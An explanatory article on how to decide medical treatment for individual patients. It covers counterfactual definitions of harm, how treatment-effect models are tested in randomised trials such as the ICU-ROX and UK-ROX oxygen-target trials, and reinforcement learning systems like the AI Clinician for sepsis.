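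The exact answers also depend on a coincidence in the numbers. Under usual care, 49% of all men took the drug and recovered, and in the trial exactly 49% of men recovered when assigned to it. If 71% of the men who took the drug under usual care had recovered instead of 70%, the first figure would have been 49.7%, which is impossible if the two groups of men are alike. Dawid and Senn treat such a contradiction, if it is too large to be due to chance, as evidence that the assumptions are false. If 65% of those men had recovered, the probability of benefit would have been between 45.5% and 49%, and the probability of harm between 17.5% and 21%. The finding that the drug kills some men would therefore still hold after a moderate change in the survey, provided that the two groups were comparable.

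### The case for using only the average

Under Dawid and Senn's rule, doctors treat a patient when the conditional average effect is positive. They can calculate this effect from the trial's figures alone. Doctors who follow the rule treat every man in the example, and 49% recover.

A doctor who gives extra weight to harm may reach a different decision. Dawid and Senn consider a rule that someone might derive from "first, do no harm", under which the probability of benefit must exceed three times the probability of harm. Three times 21% is 63%, which is more than the 49% probability of benefit, so no man gets the drug and only 21% recover. The doctor avoids killing 21 men in every hundred but lets 49 others die whom the drug would have saved. With a weight of 2, the men would get the drug, since 49% is more than 42%. The decision changes at a weight of about 2.33, and no trial or survey can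 establish the right weight.

The same argument applies to the drug that relieves pain but might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Someone who refuses it for fear of being killed remains in pain and has the same 10% risk of death as with the drug.

*The Application Matters* (2026) gives a morbid example. Someone who must play Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun can switch to a seven-chamber gun, also with one bullet. Switching cuts the risk of death from 1 in 6 to 1 in 7. If the two guns' results are independent, there is about a 12% chance (5/6 × 1/7) that switching kills a player who would otherwise have lived, and about a 14% chance (1/6 × 6/7) that it saves a player who would otherwise have died. Anyone who counts a death caused by switching as more than 1.2 times as bad as a death caused by staying should therefore keep the six-chamber gun.

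A defender of the extra weight can reply that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) takes Mueller and Pearl to be generalising the standard rule by adding a parameter for how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid harm. It also notes that the debate has considered only harm to individuals, although harm to groups should matter too. The defender's view is coherent, and people do often judge acts more severely than omissions. But it is hard to apply here because the doctor can't tell which men the drug will kill and which it will save. Withholding the drug to protect a man who cares only about surviving would cut his chance of survival from 49% to 21%.

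If recovery is all that matters, Dawid and Senn's argument settles which treatment to give. The probability of harm is still useful, because a figure of 21% would give researchers a strong reason to look for whatever distinguishes the men whom the drug kills.

### Using the patient's preferred treatment

In the example, all the extra information came from patients' choices under usual care, so one such characteristic may already be available if the doctor asks this man which treatment he would have chosen himself. Dawid and Senn show how to calculate recovery rates for men with each preference, including the rates that nobody observed directly.

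Under usual care, 70% of the men who chose the drug recovered, as did 70% of those who avoided it. The trial implies that 21% of men would recover if none took the drug. The men who avoid the drug account for all of that 21%, because they make up 30% of men and 70% of them recover without it. So none of the men who prefer the drug would recover without it. The same reasoning, applied to the trial's drug arm, shows that none of the men who prefer to avoid the drug would recover with it.

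| Patient's preference | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Men who would take it (70%) | 70% | 0% |
| Men who would avoid it (30%) | 0% | 70% |
| Women who would take it (70%) | 27% | 0% |
| Women who would avoid it (30%) | 100% | 70% |

If doctors give each man the treatment he prefers, 70% of men recover, the same rate that Mueller and Pearl hoped to reach by finding a marker. To achieve this, doctors need only compare recovery rates with and without the drug in each group. They don't need to estimate how many men the drug saves or kills.

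Preference is useful here as a characteristic of the patient, not as a reason to give patients what they want. Women who would avoid the drug do better with it, and all of them recover if they take it. If every woman followed her preference, about 40% would recover, compared with 49% if all women took the drug. The standard rule handles both sexes correctly because it compares the two recovery rates in each row.

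The method is less practical than it looks in the table. It assumes that patients under usual care received the treatment they wanted, which is false if price or a shortage kept some of them from getting the drug. It also assumes that people in the trial, people in the survey and the patient being treated form their preferences in the same way. Dawid and Senn call this assumption vital but highly questionable. Mueller and Pearl suggest that side effects and rumours of unexpected deaths may have put some people off the drug. A patient who has heard different rumours, or has already seen a model's recommendation, may state a different preference for reasons unrelated to health.

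The extreme figures of 0% and 100% are another reason for caution. Dawid and Senn prove that combining trial data with usual-care data gives exact values for benefit and harm only if, in each preference group, at least one of the two treatments leads to the same outcome for every patient. Real patient groups almost never meet this condition.

### Two definitions of harm

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "harm". *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) distinguishes two. Counterfactual harm occurs when a patient does worse with a treatment than they would have done without it. Interventionist harm occurs when a patient receives a treatment whose expected result, given the patient's relevant characteristics, is worse than without it.

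Suppose a doctor gives the drug to a man in the example without knowing his preference, and it kills him. The man has suffered counterfactual harm but not interventionist harm, because the drug offered him the better chance of recovery based on what the doctor knew. If the doctor knew that the man would have avoided the drug and gave it to him anyway, the man has suffered both. The counterfactual definition also works for more than two outcomes. *Counterfactual harm* ranks death as worst, then stopping treatment, then a full cure, so a patient who stops treatment but would have been cured without the treatment counts as harmed.

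Which definition of harm fits the maxim "first, do no harm" is a question of medical ethics. Sarvet and Stensrud note that when outcomes are uncertain, ethicists usually ask whether a doctor met a standard of due care. Two treatments often have equally good average results in trials, and a doctor may then properly use either. But each may kill some patients whom the other would have saved, so if the maxim prohibited all counterfactual harm, either choice would violate it. This is a good reason not to read "harm" in the maxim as counterfactual harm, although a doctor might still be right to give such harm some extra weight.

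Sarvet and Stensrud add that if policymakers give counterfactual harm extra weight, more people will generally die than under a policy that minimises deaths. Nobody could check whether the policy had achieved its aim either, because patients never learn whether the other treatment would have saved them. The problem disappears if a death caused by treatment counts the same as a death caused by withholding it. Clinicians would then treat when benefit exceeds harm, which is the same as treating when the average effect is positive.

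Mueller and Pearl objected in a commentary that a "counterfactual approach is vital for effective decision-making policies". In their example, the average effect among men suggests no danger, although the drug kills 21% of them. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answer that the comparison was unfair because the counterfactual analysis used the survey while the interventionist analysis used only the trial. When both use the survey, the danger also shows up in the interventionist analysis. The drug raises the risk of death by 70 percentage points among men who would avoid it and lowers it by 70 points among men who would take it. These results also show which men are in danger, which the overall figure of 21% does not.

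They then prove a result for treatments and outcomes with two possible values. Given a trial and usual-care data from comparable patients, the lower limit on the probability of harm is above zero if and only if the treatment worsens the average outcome in at least one of the two preference groups. So whenever a counterfactual analysis shows that a treatment must harm somebody, an ordinary comparison of averages shows it too.

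This answers the charge that doctors who ignore counterfactuals will miss a danger the data could have revealed. But the two analyses agree only on whether the data prove that some harm occurs. Both can fail to detect real harm. Two doctors who agree that a drug harms some men can also still choose differently. If neither knows what the patient would have preferred, the doctor who follows the average will prescribe the drug, and the doctor who gives harm three times the weight of benefit will not.

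### An upper limit on harm

The probability of harm is rarely known exactly, so critics of the counterfactual approach also argue that it will usually give no clear advice. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that a decision-maker who has only a range of possible values could minimise the largest possible regret, choose the option with the best worst case, or assign probabilities to the values in the range. These methods can lead to different treatments, so choosing between them is another subjective decision.

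Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, reply that the range is often enough. Take the rule that benefit must exceed three times harm. Since benefit equals harm plus the average effect, the condition becomes

harm + average effect > 3 × harm

which means that harm must be less than half the average effect. With an average effect of 28 points, the doctor only has to show that the probability of harm is below 14%. One of Dawid and Senn's own examples illustrates the point. They gave a set of usual-care figures that narrows the probability of harm only to between 0 and 12%, in order to show that the extra data fail to determine it. But 12% is below 14%, so the rule already supports treatment.

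Watson and Beckers construct a harder case. The trial is the same, with recovery rates of 49% and 21%, and 70% of patients again take the drug under usual care. This time 40% of those who take it recover, as do about 47% of those who avoid it. The trial alone allows a probability of harm of up to 0.21. To see what the usual-care data add, we can repeat the calculation for each preference group:

- Patients who would take the drug have a 40% chance of recovery with it and a 10% chance without it. At most 10% of them can recover only without it.
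- Patients who would avoid the drug have a 70% chance of recovery with it and about a 47% chance without it. At most 30% of them can recover only without it, because only 30% die when they take it.

Weighting these by group size gives 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.16. This is still above 0.14, so the rule gives no answer.

Watson and Beckers add an assumption called stochastic monotonicity. It allows chance to affect each patient's outcome, even after accounting for every hidden fact about the patient, but requires that, for every combination of those facts, the probability of recovery is at least as high with the drug as without it. An older and stricter assumption, ordinary monotonicity, holds that the drug never turns a recovery into a death, which makes the probability of harm zero by definition. Under stochastic monotonicity, a patient who would have lived without the drug may still,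 by chance, die with it, provided that the drug did not lower that patient's probability of recovery.

The assumption lowers the upper limit because it rules out patients who are certain to die with the drug and certain to live without it. In each preference group, the highest possible probability of harm falls to c × d / (c + d), where c is the chance of recovery without the drug and d is the chance of death with it. This gives about 0.086 for patients who would take the drug and 0.183 for those who would avoid it. The weighted average is 0.115, which is below 0.14, so the rule now supports treatment.

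| Evidence and assumptions | Probability of harm | Decision if harm has a weight of 3 | Highest weight that still supports treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 0 to 0.21 | Undecided | 2.33 |
| Trial and usual-care data | 0 to 0.16 | Undecided | 2.75 |
| Both, with stochastic monotonicity | 0 to 0.115 | Treat | 3.44 |
| Both, with ordinary monotonicity | 0 | Treat | No limit |

The data can refute stochastic monotonicity but can't confirm it. If the assumption holds, the recovery rate under usual care must lie between the rates with everyone treated and with no one treated. Here it is 42%, between 49% and 21%, so the assumption is possible. For the men in Mueller and Pearl's example it is 70%, so the assumption is false. Passing this test shows only that some explanation of the data satisfies the assumption, and the true explanation may not.

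Assuming stochastic monotonicity also does little to help a doctor who disagrees with a model about whether a drug helps or harms. If the model correctly predicts that the drug raises the risk of death in patients like this one, the drug must lower the chance of recovery for at least some of them. Stochastic monotonicity rules this out, so assuming it amounts to rejecting the model's prediction.

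It also changes what counts as harm. In the worst case that the assumption allows, 70% of the patients who would take the drug have a one-in-seven chance of recovery whether they take it or not. Yet about 12% of them (1/7 × 6/7) count as harmed, because they would happen to recover without the drug but not with it. By the same calculation, an ineffective drug would have a 25% probability of harm in patients with an even chance of recovery. Watson and Beckers recognise that a weight chosen for fixed outcomes is therefore too strict for outcomes that depend on chance, and suggest using the figure for an ineffective treatment as a reference point when setting a new weight.

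They set aside the ethical objection to giving harm extra weight and assume that a new treatment should meet a higher standard than withholding it, which is the default. Their result makes the counterfactual rule easier to use but doesn't show that anyone should use it. Whenever the counterfactual rule supports treatment, Dawid and Senn's simpler rule does too, because harm can be below half the average effect only if that effect is positive. The two rules can differ only when a doctor following the counterfactual rule would withhold a drug that improves the average outcome.

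The upper limit is hard to meet when effects are smaller. In the invented trial that cut deaths from 20% to 15%, a weight of 3 would require a probability of harm below 2.5%, but the trial result alone is consistent with any probability up to 15%.

### Reading a display of "what would have happened"

Some models already show clinicians counterfactual results for specific treatments. *Bridging the gap between hepatocellular carcinoma management guidelines and personalised medicine* describes a Bayesian network for liver cancer, a model of the probabilities linking patients' characteristics, treatments and outcomes. For 10 selected patients, the researchers changed both the treatment and the wait before it, then calculated how long each patient would have survived. Calculated survival was longer in 3 cases and shorter in 7.

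Such a result depends on an assumption about how a patient's outcomes under the two treatments are related, because no record contains both, although a clinician might read it as an established fact about the patient. Consider a patient in the trial where 10% died in each arm, who took the drug and died. If the drug does nothing, this patient would have died without it. If it saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%, this patient would have lived without it. If every patient has a 90% chance of survival under either option, and the two outcomes are independent, this patient would have had a 90% chance of surviving without it. Three programs could therefore calculate this patient's chance of survival without the drug as 0%, 100% and 90%, and all three would fit the trial data perfectly. Usual-care data might rule out some of these answers, but only if the patients in the records are comparable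 to those in the trial.

A display shown before treatment has a similar problem. Suppose a sound model gives a patient a 20% risk of death without the drug and a 24% risk with it. Showing the patient dying with the drug and surviving without it would go too far, because that description is true of only 4% to 24% of such patients, depending on how the two outcomes are related.

Even the two separate risks depend on assumptions that a display may not mention. For a model trained on ordinary records, these are that its developers dealt with confounding and that the records include enough similar patients under both treatments. The liver cancer researchers give the example of a 40-year-old with a tumour smaller than 2 cm and no sign of cirrhosis. Doctors would normally remove such a tumour and would hardly ever offer only supportive care, so the records contain too few cases for the network to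 estimate this patient's outcome under supportive care. The researchers accept that the network will probably give no counterfactual result for this patient. A program that displayed one anyway would be extrapolating from patients who differ in ways that matter.

The link between a patient's outcome with the drug and their outcome without it matters to the choice of treatment only for someone who considers a death caused by the drug worse than a death caused by going without it. If a patient holds that view, the doctor should give them the full range for the probability of harm, which is 4% to 24% in this example.

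## Testing individual predictions in randomised trials

Nobody can observe a drug's effect on one patient, but a finished trial can test a model's predictions for groups of patients. If the model predicts that the drug will harm 2,000 of the trial's patients, about half of them will have been randomly assigned to take it, and their outcomes can be compared with those of the half who were not.

### Calibration for benefit

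Analysts first fix the model so that the trial's results can't influence it. They then use it to predict the treatment effect for each trial patient from characteristics recorded before treatment. They group the patients by predicted effect and, within each group, subtract the death rate in the untreated arm from the death rate in the treated arm. The model is calibrated for benefit if these observed effects match each group's average predicted effect. Ordinary calibration compares predicted risks with observed risks, and a model can be well calibrated in that sense but still predict treatment effects incorrectly.

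Take the invented trial of 10,000 patients in which a drug cut deaths from 20% to 15%. Suppose a model built on other data divides the patients like this:

| Model's prediction | Patients per arm | Predicted change in deaths | Died without the drug | Died with the drug | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1,000 | +4 points | 100 (10%) | 110 (11%) | +1 point |
| Moderate benefit | 2,000 | −4.5 points | 400 (20%) | 300 (15%) | −5 points |
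| Large benefit | 2,000 | −10 points | 500 (25%) | 340 (17%) | −8 points |

The model ranks the groups correctly, and its average prediction of −5 points matches the trial. But it exaggerates the differences between patients. Its predictions span 14 points and the observed effects span only 9, which is typical of a model that has partly fitted chance variation in its training data.

The group with predicted harm matters most to a doctor who is deciding whether to withhold the drug. Even with 2,000 people in this group, the observed increase of 1 point has a 95% interval from −1.7 to +3.7. The trial is therefore evidence against an increase as large as 4 points, but it can't establish whether the drug harms these patients, helps them slightly or does nothing.

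A model can also be well calibrated when treatment has opposite effects on patients within a group, because those effects cancel out in the group's average. Sorting patients by the model's own predictions would never separate these patients.

### The c-for-benefit

Another measure, the c-for-benefit, tests whether the model correctly ranks patients by benefit. Analysts pair each treated patient with an untreated patient who has a similar predicted benefit. The pair's observed benefit is 1 if only the untreated patient died, −1 if only the treated patient died, and 0 if both had the same outcome. Analysts then compare pairs whose observed benefits differ. The c-for-benefit is the share of these comparisons in which the pair with the larger predicted benefit also has the larger observed benefit. A model that ranks patients at random scores 0.5.

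A perfect score would be 1, but no realistic model comes close, because chance has a large influence on who dies within a pair. Even a model that knew all the death rates exactly would get only about 59% of comparisons right between a pair from the "large benefit" group in the table and a pair from the "harm" group, so a score of 0.55 is better than it looks.

The measure also does not reflect the size of the predictions. Adding 10 points to every predicted benefit would leave the ranking unchanged, but the model would recommend the drug to everybody.

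### The value of a treatment rule

A treatment rule assigns each patient a treatment based on their characteristics. Here the rule could be to give the drug unless the model predicts harm. The value of a rule is the average outcome if doctors follow it for everyone. Analysts can estimate this from the trial patients who happened to receive what the rule recommends. In the example, these are the untreated patients in the "harm" group, of whom 10% died, and the treated patients in the other two groups, of whom 15% and 17% died. Weighting these rates by group size gives an estimated death rate of 14.8% under the rule.

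| Policy | Deaths per 100 patients |
|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 14.8 |
| Give everyone the drug | 15.0 |
| Toss a coin for each patient | 17.5 |
| Give no one the drug | 20.0 |
| Do the opposite of what the rule recommends | 20.2 |

Someone promoting the model could truthfully claim that it prevents 5.4, 2.7 or 0.2 deaths per hundred patients, depending on the comparison. The relevant figure is 0.2 for a doctor who would otherwise follow the trial's average result and prescribe the drug to everyone.

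If the drug has side effects, the rule also spares a fifth of patients from them. Analysts can account for this by calculating the net benefit, which is the number of deaths prevented minus the harm of treatment. Suppose a doctor would treat at most 50 patients to prevent one death, so that the harm of treating 100 patients is equivalent to 2 deaths. Giving all 100 the drug prevents 5 deaths and does harm equivalent to 2, a net benefit of 3. Following the rule means treating 80 of them, which prevents 5.2 deaths and does harm equivalent to 1.6, a net benefit of 3.6.

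In 2020, Romain Pirracchio and colleagues used net benefit to study corticosteroids for septic shock, a severe infection with dangerously low blood pressure. According to *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?*, they modelled data from 2,548 patients in four trials. They concluded that choosing whom to treat by predicted effect gave a positive net benefit. This is an estimate, because no doctor in those trials was following that rule. Random assignment removes confounding from such estimates, a protection often missing from off-policy evaluation, which uses records of patients treated under other rules.

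### Oxygen targets in intensive care

Intensive care patients on ventilators usually need extra oxygen, but nobody knows how much is best. Too little can damage the organs, and too much can injure the lungs. Doctors usually set a target for oxygen saturation, which is the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin carrying oxygen and can be estimated with a clip on the finger.

In *Heterogeneity of treatment effect*, Martin and Grocott (2025) list eleven randomised trials of oxygen therapy in critically ill adults and count only three that showed a difference in their main outcome. They offer several possible explanations for the lack of an overall effect: the choice of oxygen target may not matter, the trials may not have kept oxygen levels in the two arms far enough apart, or lower targets may help some patients and harm others.

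In *Individualized Treatment Effects of Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adults*, Buell, Spicer and colleagues (2024) investigated the last explanation. They trained an effect model on PILOT, a trial at one American medical centre that compared targets of 90%, 94% and 98%. They excluded the 94% group, leaving 808 patients with the 90% target and 874 with the 98% target. The inputs, chosen in advance, included age, diagnosis, vital signs, blood tests, ventilator settings and predicted risk of death. They compared six machine learning methods on PILOT patients held back from training and kept the one that best ranked those patients by benefit.

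They then applied the finished model to ICU-ROX, a trial of 965 patients in 21 intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand. Neither trial had found an average difference between its arms, but for ICU-ROX patients the model's predicted effects of the lower target ranged from a fall of 27.2 percentage points in 28-day mortality to a rise of 34.4. Buell and colleagues sorted the patients into thirds by predicted effect and compared the randomised arms within each third.

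| Third of ICU-ROX patients | Died, lower target | Died, higher target | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to do better with the lower target | 54 of 165 (32.7%) | 61 of 157 (38.9%) | −6.1 points (−16.5 to 4.3) |
| Predicted to do about equally well | 47 of 164 (28.7%) | 45 of 158 (28.5%) | 0.2 points (−9.6 to 10.0) |
| Predicted to do better with the higher target | 51 of 155 (32.9%) | 33 of 166 (19.9%) | 13.0 points (3.5 to 22.6) |

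The differences follow the predicted order. If the target's effect were the same in all three groups, chance would produce variation this large only about 2% of the time. The evidence is much stronger for the patients predicted to need more oxygen than for those predicted to need less, for whom the interval includes zero. The c-for-benefit was 0.55, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.60, whose lower end is at or barely above the 0.50 expected from random ranking.

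Buell and colleagues also report that the model was well calibrated. But the uncertainty in each third was about 10 points either way, so the check could miss large errors. It is also a weak test of the most extreme predictions. If a doctor is told that the lower target would raise a patient's risk of death by 34 points, the 13-point difference in the top third doesn't confirm that number.

Testing the model in another trial, in different countries and years, was a demanding check that many earlier studies had skipped. But the two trials compared different treatments. The lower target was 88–92% in PILOT and 91–96% in ICU-ROX, so a patient at 95% would have been above the range in PILOT but within it in ICU-ROX. The model performed worse when the researchers instead trained it on ICU-ROX and tested it on PILOT. They attribute this to having fewer patients to train on, which is plausible but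 untested.

### What the 6.4-point estimate compares

Buell and colleagues estimate that overall mortality would have been 6.4 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.9 to 10.9) if every ICU-ROX patient had received the target predicted to be best for them, instead of the one they were randomly assigned. In an editorial quoted by UChicago Medicine's *Personalized oxygenation could improve outcomes for patients on ventilators*, the critical care specialist Derek Angus wrote that "the consequences are staggering" if the results were true and generalisable.

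The results by third imply a smaller gain for that comparison. Of the 965 patients, 291 (30.2%) died. If everyone in the first third had died at the rate seen with the lower target, and everyone in the last third at the rate seen with the higher target, with no change in the middle third, about 261 patients (27.1%) would have died, a reduction of 3.1 percentage points. The gain is limited because about half the patients in the outer thirds had already received the recommended target by chance.

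Comparing the rule with its opposite gives the figure of 6.4. Giving all the patients in the outer thirds the wrong target would have led to about 323 deaths, or 33.4%, which is 6.4 points more than under the rule. The published estimate therefore seems to be the difference between the best and worst assignments, unless it comes from a finer calculation that happens to give the same answer. The improvement over random assignment would be about half as large.

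Neither comparison quite fits an ordinary hospital, where doctors don't choose oxygen targets at random. In ICU-ROX, the "higher target" arm received usual oxygen therapy, with doctors free to aim anywhere from 91% to 100%. By the same calculation, about 29.1% of patients would have died if all had received this usual care. The rule's advantage over usual care is about 2 percentage points. All of it comes from the third of patients predicted to do better with less oxygen, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 5.5.

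The trial doesn't establish that following the model's advice would save two more lives per hundred ventilated patients, though that would still be a remarkable result for a change that needs no new drug. The best-supported part of the advice, giving some patients more oxygen, largely matches what they would have received anyway.

### Why a null average does not settle the question

The much larger UK-ROX trial was published the following year (Martin, Gould and colleagues, 2025, *Conservative Oxygen Therapy in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients*). It tested conservative oxygen therapy, which aims to give as little extra oxygen as is safe. The trial randomised 16,500 patients in 97 British intensive care units to an oxygen saturation target of 90% or to usual oxygen therapy. The lower target did not reduce deaths. By 90 days, 35.4% of patients had died with the lower target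 and 34.9% with usual care, an adjusted difference of 0.7 percentage points (confidence interval −0.7 to 2.0).

This is good evidence against lowering the target for everyone, but it neither refutes nor supports the model, which never recommended that policy. Suppose the lower target reduced mortality by 6.1 points in a third of the British patients, raised it by 13 points in 21% and made no difference to the rest. Average mortality would rise by 0.7 points, exactly as in UK-ROX. A target that had almost no effect on anyone would produce the same average.

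The average result rules out some combinations of effects. If UK-ROX patients had fallen into three equal groups with the same effects as in ICU-ROX, mortality would have risen by about 2.4 percentage points, slightly above the upper limit in UK-ROX. This is only weak evidence against the model, because the ICU-ROX effects are uncertain and UK-ROX made a different comparison. Average saturation in UK-ROX was 93.3% in the conservative arm and 95.1% in the usual-care arm. Skrifvars and Aneman (2025), in *Restrictive Oxygen Use Did Not Improve Outcomes in the UK ROX Study*, question whether such a small difference matters physiologically. They also point out that 6,589 patients were excluded because of a "clinical decision", with little further explanation. If doctors excluded the patients they thought most sensitive to oxygen, the trial would have missed some of the people for whom the target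 mattered most.

Martin and colleagues found no significant variation in the effect by diagnosis, ethnic group or severity of illness. That counts against simple rules such as "more oxygen for sepsis", though the results for sepsis leaned in the direction Buell and colleagues reported. Comparing diagnoses one at a time doesn't test the model's predictions, because the model combines many characteristics, of which the most influential were blood pressure, heart rate, age and the level of carbon dioxide in the blood.

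A proper test would be to calculate the model's prediction for every UK-ROX patient and compare the trial arms within each third of the predictions. With nearly 5,500 patients per third, the 95% interval would be about 2.5 percentage points either way, compared with 10 in ICU-ROX, so the test would very likely detect differences of 6 or 13 points. Martin and colleagues planned a machine learning analysis of how the effect varies between patients, which Skrifvars and Aneman described as under way in July 2025, but it could produce a new model instead of testing the existing one. No published study appears to have tested Buell and colleagues' model in a third trial, or in patients treated according to its advice.

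Mega-ROX could provide an even larger test. It has enrolled 40,000 patients in 137 intensive care units across 14 countries, according to MRINZ, the New Zealand research institute leading the trial. The investigators expected the effect of oxygen therapy to differ between kinds of patient, according to the trial's description by ANZICS, the Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society. The overall result doesn't seem to have appeared yet. At the June 2026 Critical Care Reviews meeting, the investigators presented LOGICAL, a trial nested within Mega-ROX, but the programme did not include the main result.

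LOGICAL studied 1,840 unconscious patients after cardiac arrest, many of whom would have had brain injury from lack of oxygen. Chapman (2026), in *Oxygen targets don't change outcomes after cardiac arrest*, reports that 38.2% of patients recovered well with conservative oxygen and 39.7% with liberal oxygen, a difference well within the range of chance. Buell and colleagues had suggested that lower targets might help people with acute brain injury, but this result weakens the case for treating that suggestion as a rule.

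It is less damaging to the model itself. Of the 166 ICU-ROX patients with brain injury from lack of oxygen, the model placed 84 in the third predicted to do better with a lower oxygen target and 36 in the third predicted to do better with a higher one. A doctor who remembers only "brain injury means less oxygen" would contradict the model for about one in five of these patients.

### Models that fail in the next trial

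A model that works in one trial may have learned something peculiar to that trial. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud and colleagues tested this in several independent trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. Their models predicted patients' outcomes accurately within the trial used to build them, but no better than chance in the other trials. Training a model on several trials combined, then testing it on the one left out, didn't solve the problem.

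These were outcome models, so their failure doesn't show that effect models will fail. A model's predictions of how ill patients are in a new trial might be wrong by the same amount with and without the drug, and subtracting one prediction from the other would then remove the error. But this is only slightly reassuring, because effects are usually smaller than the differences in outcome between patients and much harder to estimate. Chekroud and colleagues' result is a good reason to distrust an effect model that has been checked only on patients from its own trial, even if the analysts held those patients back from training.

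One successful transfer isn't conclusive either, especially when analysts are testing many models and the successes are more likely to attract attention. *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* describes another reanalysis, by Shah and colleagues, of ProCESS and ARISE, two trials of a protocol for the early treatment of septic shock. They divided patients into fifths by predicted benefit. In the fifth with the lowest predicted benefit, 31% died with the protocol and 23% with usual care. In the fifth with the highest, 21% died with the protocol and 31% with usual care. The review describes this result as intriguing but says it needs prospective validation. Both comparisons come from the extremes of the ranking, where false subgroup findings would also look most impressive.

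### Randomising access to the recommendation

All the tests so far use finished trials to estimate what would have happened if doctors had followed a model. In the strongest test, researchers randomise patients so that only one group's doctors receive the model's recommendation, then compare the two groups' outcomes. This measures the effect of providing the recommendation in practice, including when a blood test result arrives too late for the model to use, a doctor ignores the advice or a nurse can't keep the patient at the chosen target.

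Randomising patients can blur the comparison, because a doctor who sees recommendations for some patients may begin to treat others the same way. Researchers can avoid this by randomising doctors or whole hospitals, but they then need more patients, since those treated in the same place tend to have similar outcomes.

Such trials can need very large numbers of patients if the model usually agrees with what doctors would have done. In the invented example, the rule withholds the drug from only one patient in five and lowers overall mortality by 0.2 percentage points. A trial would need about 500,000 patients per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Randomising only the patients for whom the model advises against the drug would reduce the number to about 15,000 per arm, because the difference among them is 1 percentage point. If the model's prediction of a 4-point difference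 were correct, about 1,000 per arm would be enough.

A trial that concentrates on patients for whom the model contradicts earlier trial evidence also helps doctors decide which to follow in such cases. Such a trial is ethical only if there is real doubt about which treatment is better for these patients. If a large trial has already shown that a drug saves lives, a doctor may reasonably demand good evidence from existing data before randomising patients to go without it.

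A trial of an automated system doesn't necessarily test individual recommendations. In August 2026, CU Anschutz (2026), the University of Colorado's medical campus, announced the results of SAVE-O2 AI, which randomised 300 hospital patients to automated oxygen adjustment or standard care. The automated group spent 85% of the time within the target range, compared with 63% for standard care. But O2matic's *Randomized U.S. Trial Finds Autonomous System Improves Precision of Hospital Oxygen Therapy* (2026), a press release from the device's maker, gives the target as 90–96% for everyone. The trial therefore tested how well a machine can keep patients within a range, not whether different patients need different ranges. The device could still be useful in a trial of individual targets, because difficulty keeping patients at their targets has weakened many earlier oxygen trials.

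PETRUSHKA, a project on choosing antidepressants, is closer to the design needed. Its published protocol describes a plan to compare usual care with the use of a web-based tool that combines predictions based on a patient's characteristics with the preferences of the patient and the clinician. Patients who use the tool might do better because the predictions are accurate, because it prompts a longer conversation about side effects, or because people are more likely to keep taking a drug they helped to choose.

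For the patient, any of these would be a good reason to use the tool. To find out whether the individual predictions contribute anything, researchers could add a third group that receives the same tool and conversation, but with average trial results in place of the predictions. If the two groups with the tool did equally well, the predictions would not explain the improvement, and doctors would have no reason from that trial to prefer them to the average.

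## Recommendations learned from past treatment records

Trials leave many decisions in intensive care untested. A trial may compare two drugs, but a doctor also has to choose the dose for the next few hours and adjust it as the patient gets better or worse. Hospitals have recorded huge numbers of these decisions along with the patients' outcomes, and developers can use the records to learn a treatment rule. The rule's advice for one patient may contradict a trial, even though the treatments in the records were not randomly assigned.

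### How the AI Clinician learned its rule

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommends treatment for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors raise a septic patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and drugs called vasopressors, but they disagree about the right balance. Komorowski's team trained the system on records of 17,083 intensive care admissions.

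Drudi, Mollura and colleagues (2024), in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, rebuilt the system on a similar set of records. They cut each record into four-hour blocks and described each block by 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted similar blocks into 750 groups, called states. They divided fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, including zero, giving 25 possible treatments in every block.

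The algorithm then counts how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each treatment. A patient who survives for 90 days earns a reward of +100, and one who dies earns −100. Working back from these endings, the algorithm gives every state a value:

V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s′, s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s is the current state, a is a treatment, and T(s′, s, a) is the share of patients in state s who moved to state s′ after receiving that treatment. R(s′) is the reward on reaching s′, which is zero until the patient survives or dies, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the reward is 100 for survival and −100 for death, and one treatment leads directly to survival for 80% of patients and death for 20%. Ignoring the discount, that treatment is worth 80 − 20, or 60. If another treatment takes 70% of patients to a state worth 90 and 30%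 to a state worth 10, it is worth 63 + 3, or 66, and the algorithm recommends it. This approach, called reinforcement learning, can find treatments whose benefits appear only several steps later.

The calculation assumes that a patient's future depends only on the current state and treatment. It therefore treats two patients with the same blood pressure alike, even if one is recovering and the other is deteriorating. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that the AI Clinician ignores earlier states, so it could recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose that go against usual practice.

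Komorowski and colleagues concluded from past records that their system chose better treatments on average than human clinicians, according to *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's critical appraisal of a later study. Researchers have since shown doctors the system's advice in experiments, but *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) still describes most of the evidence for such models as retrospective and hypothesis-generating. Practitioners also doubt that they could carry out some of the dosing advice. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025) set out to address this problem in *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing with End-to-end Recurrent Q-learning for Dual Vasopressor Control*.

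### Reasons for treatment that the record leaves out

Sicker patients receive more treatment, so treatment can look harmful in the records. Hiroto, Nishikimi and Shime (2026), in *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, cite a study in which only 17% of patients on very high vasopressor doses survived. They caution that the high dose may simply be a marker of extremely severe shock.

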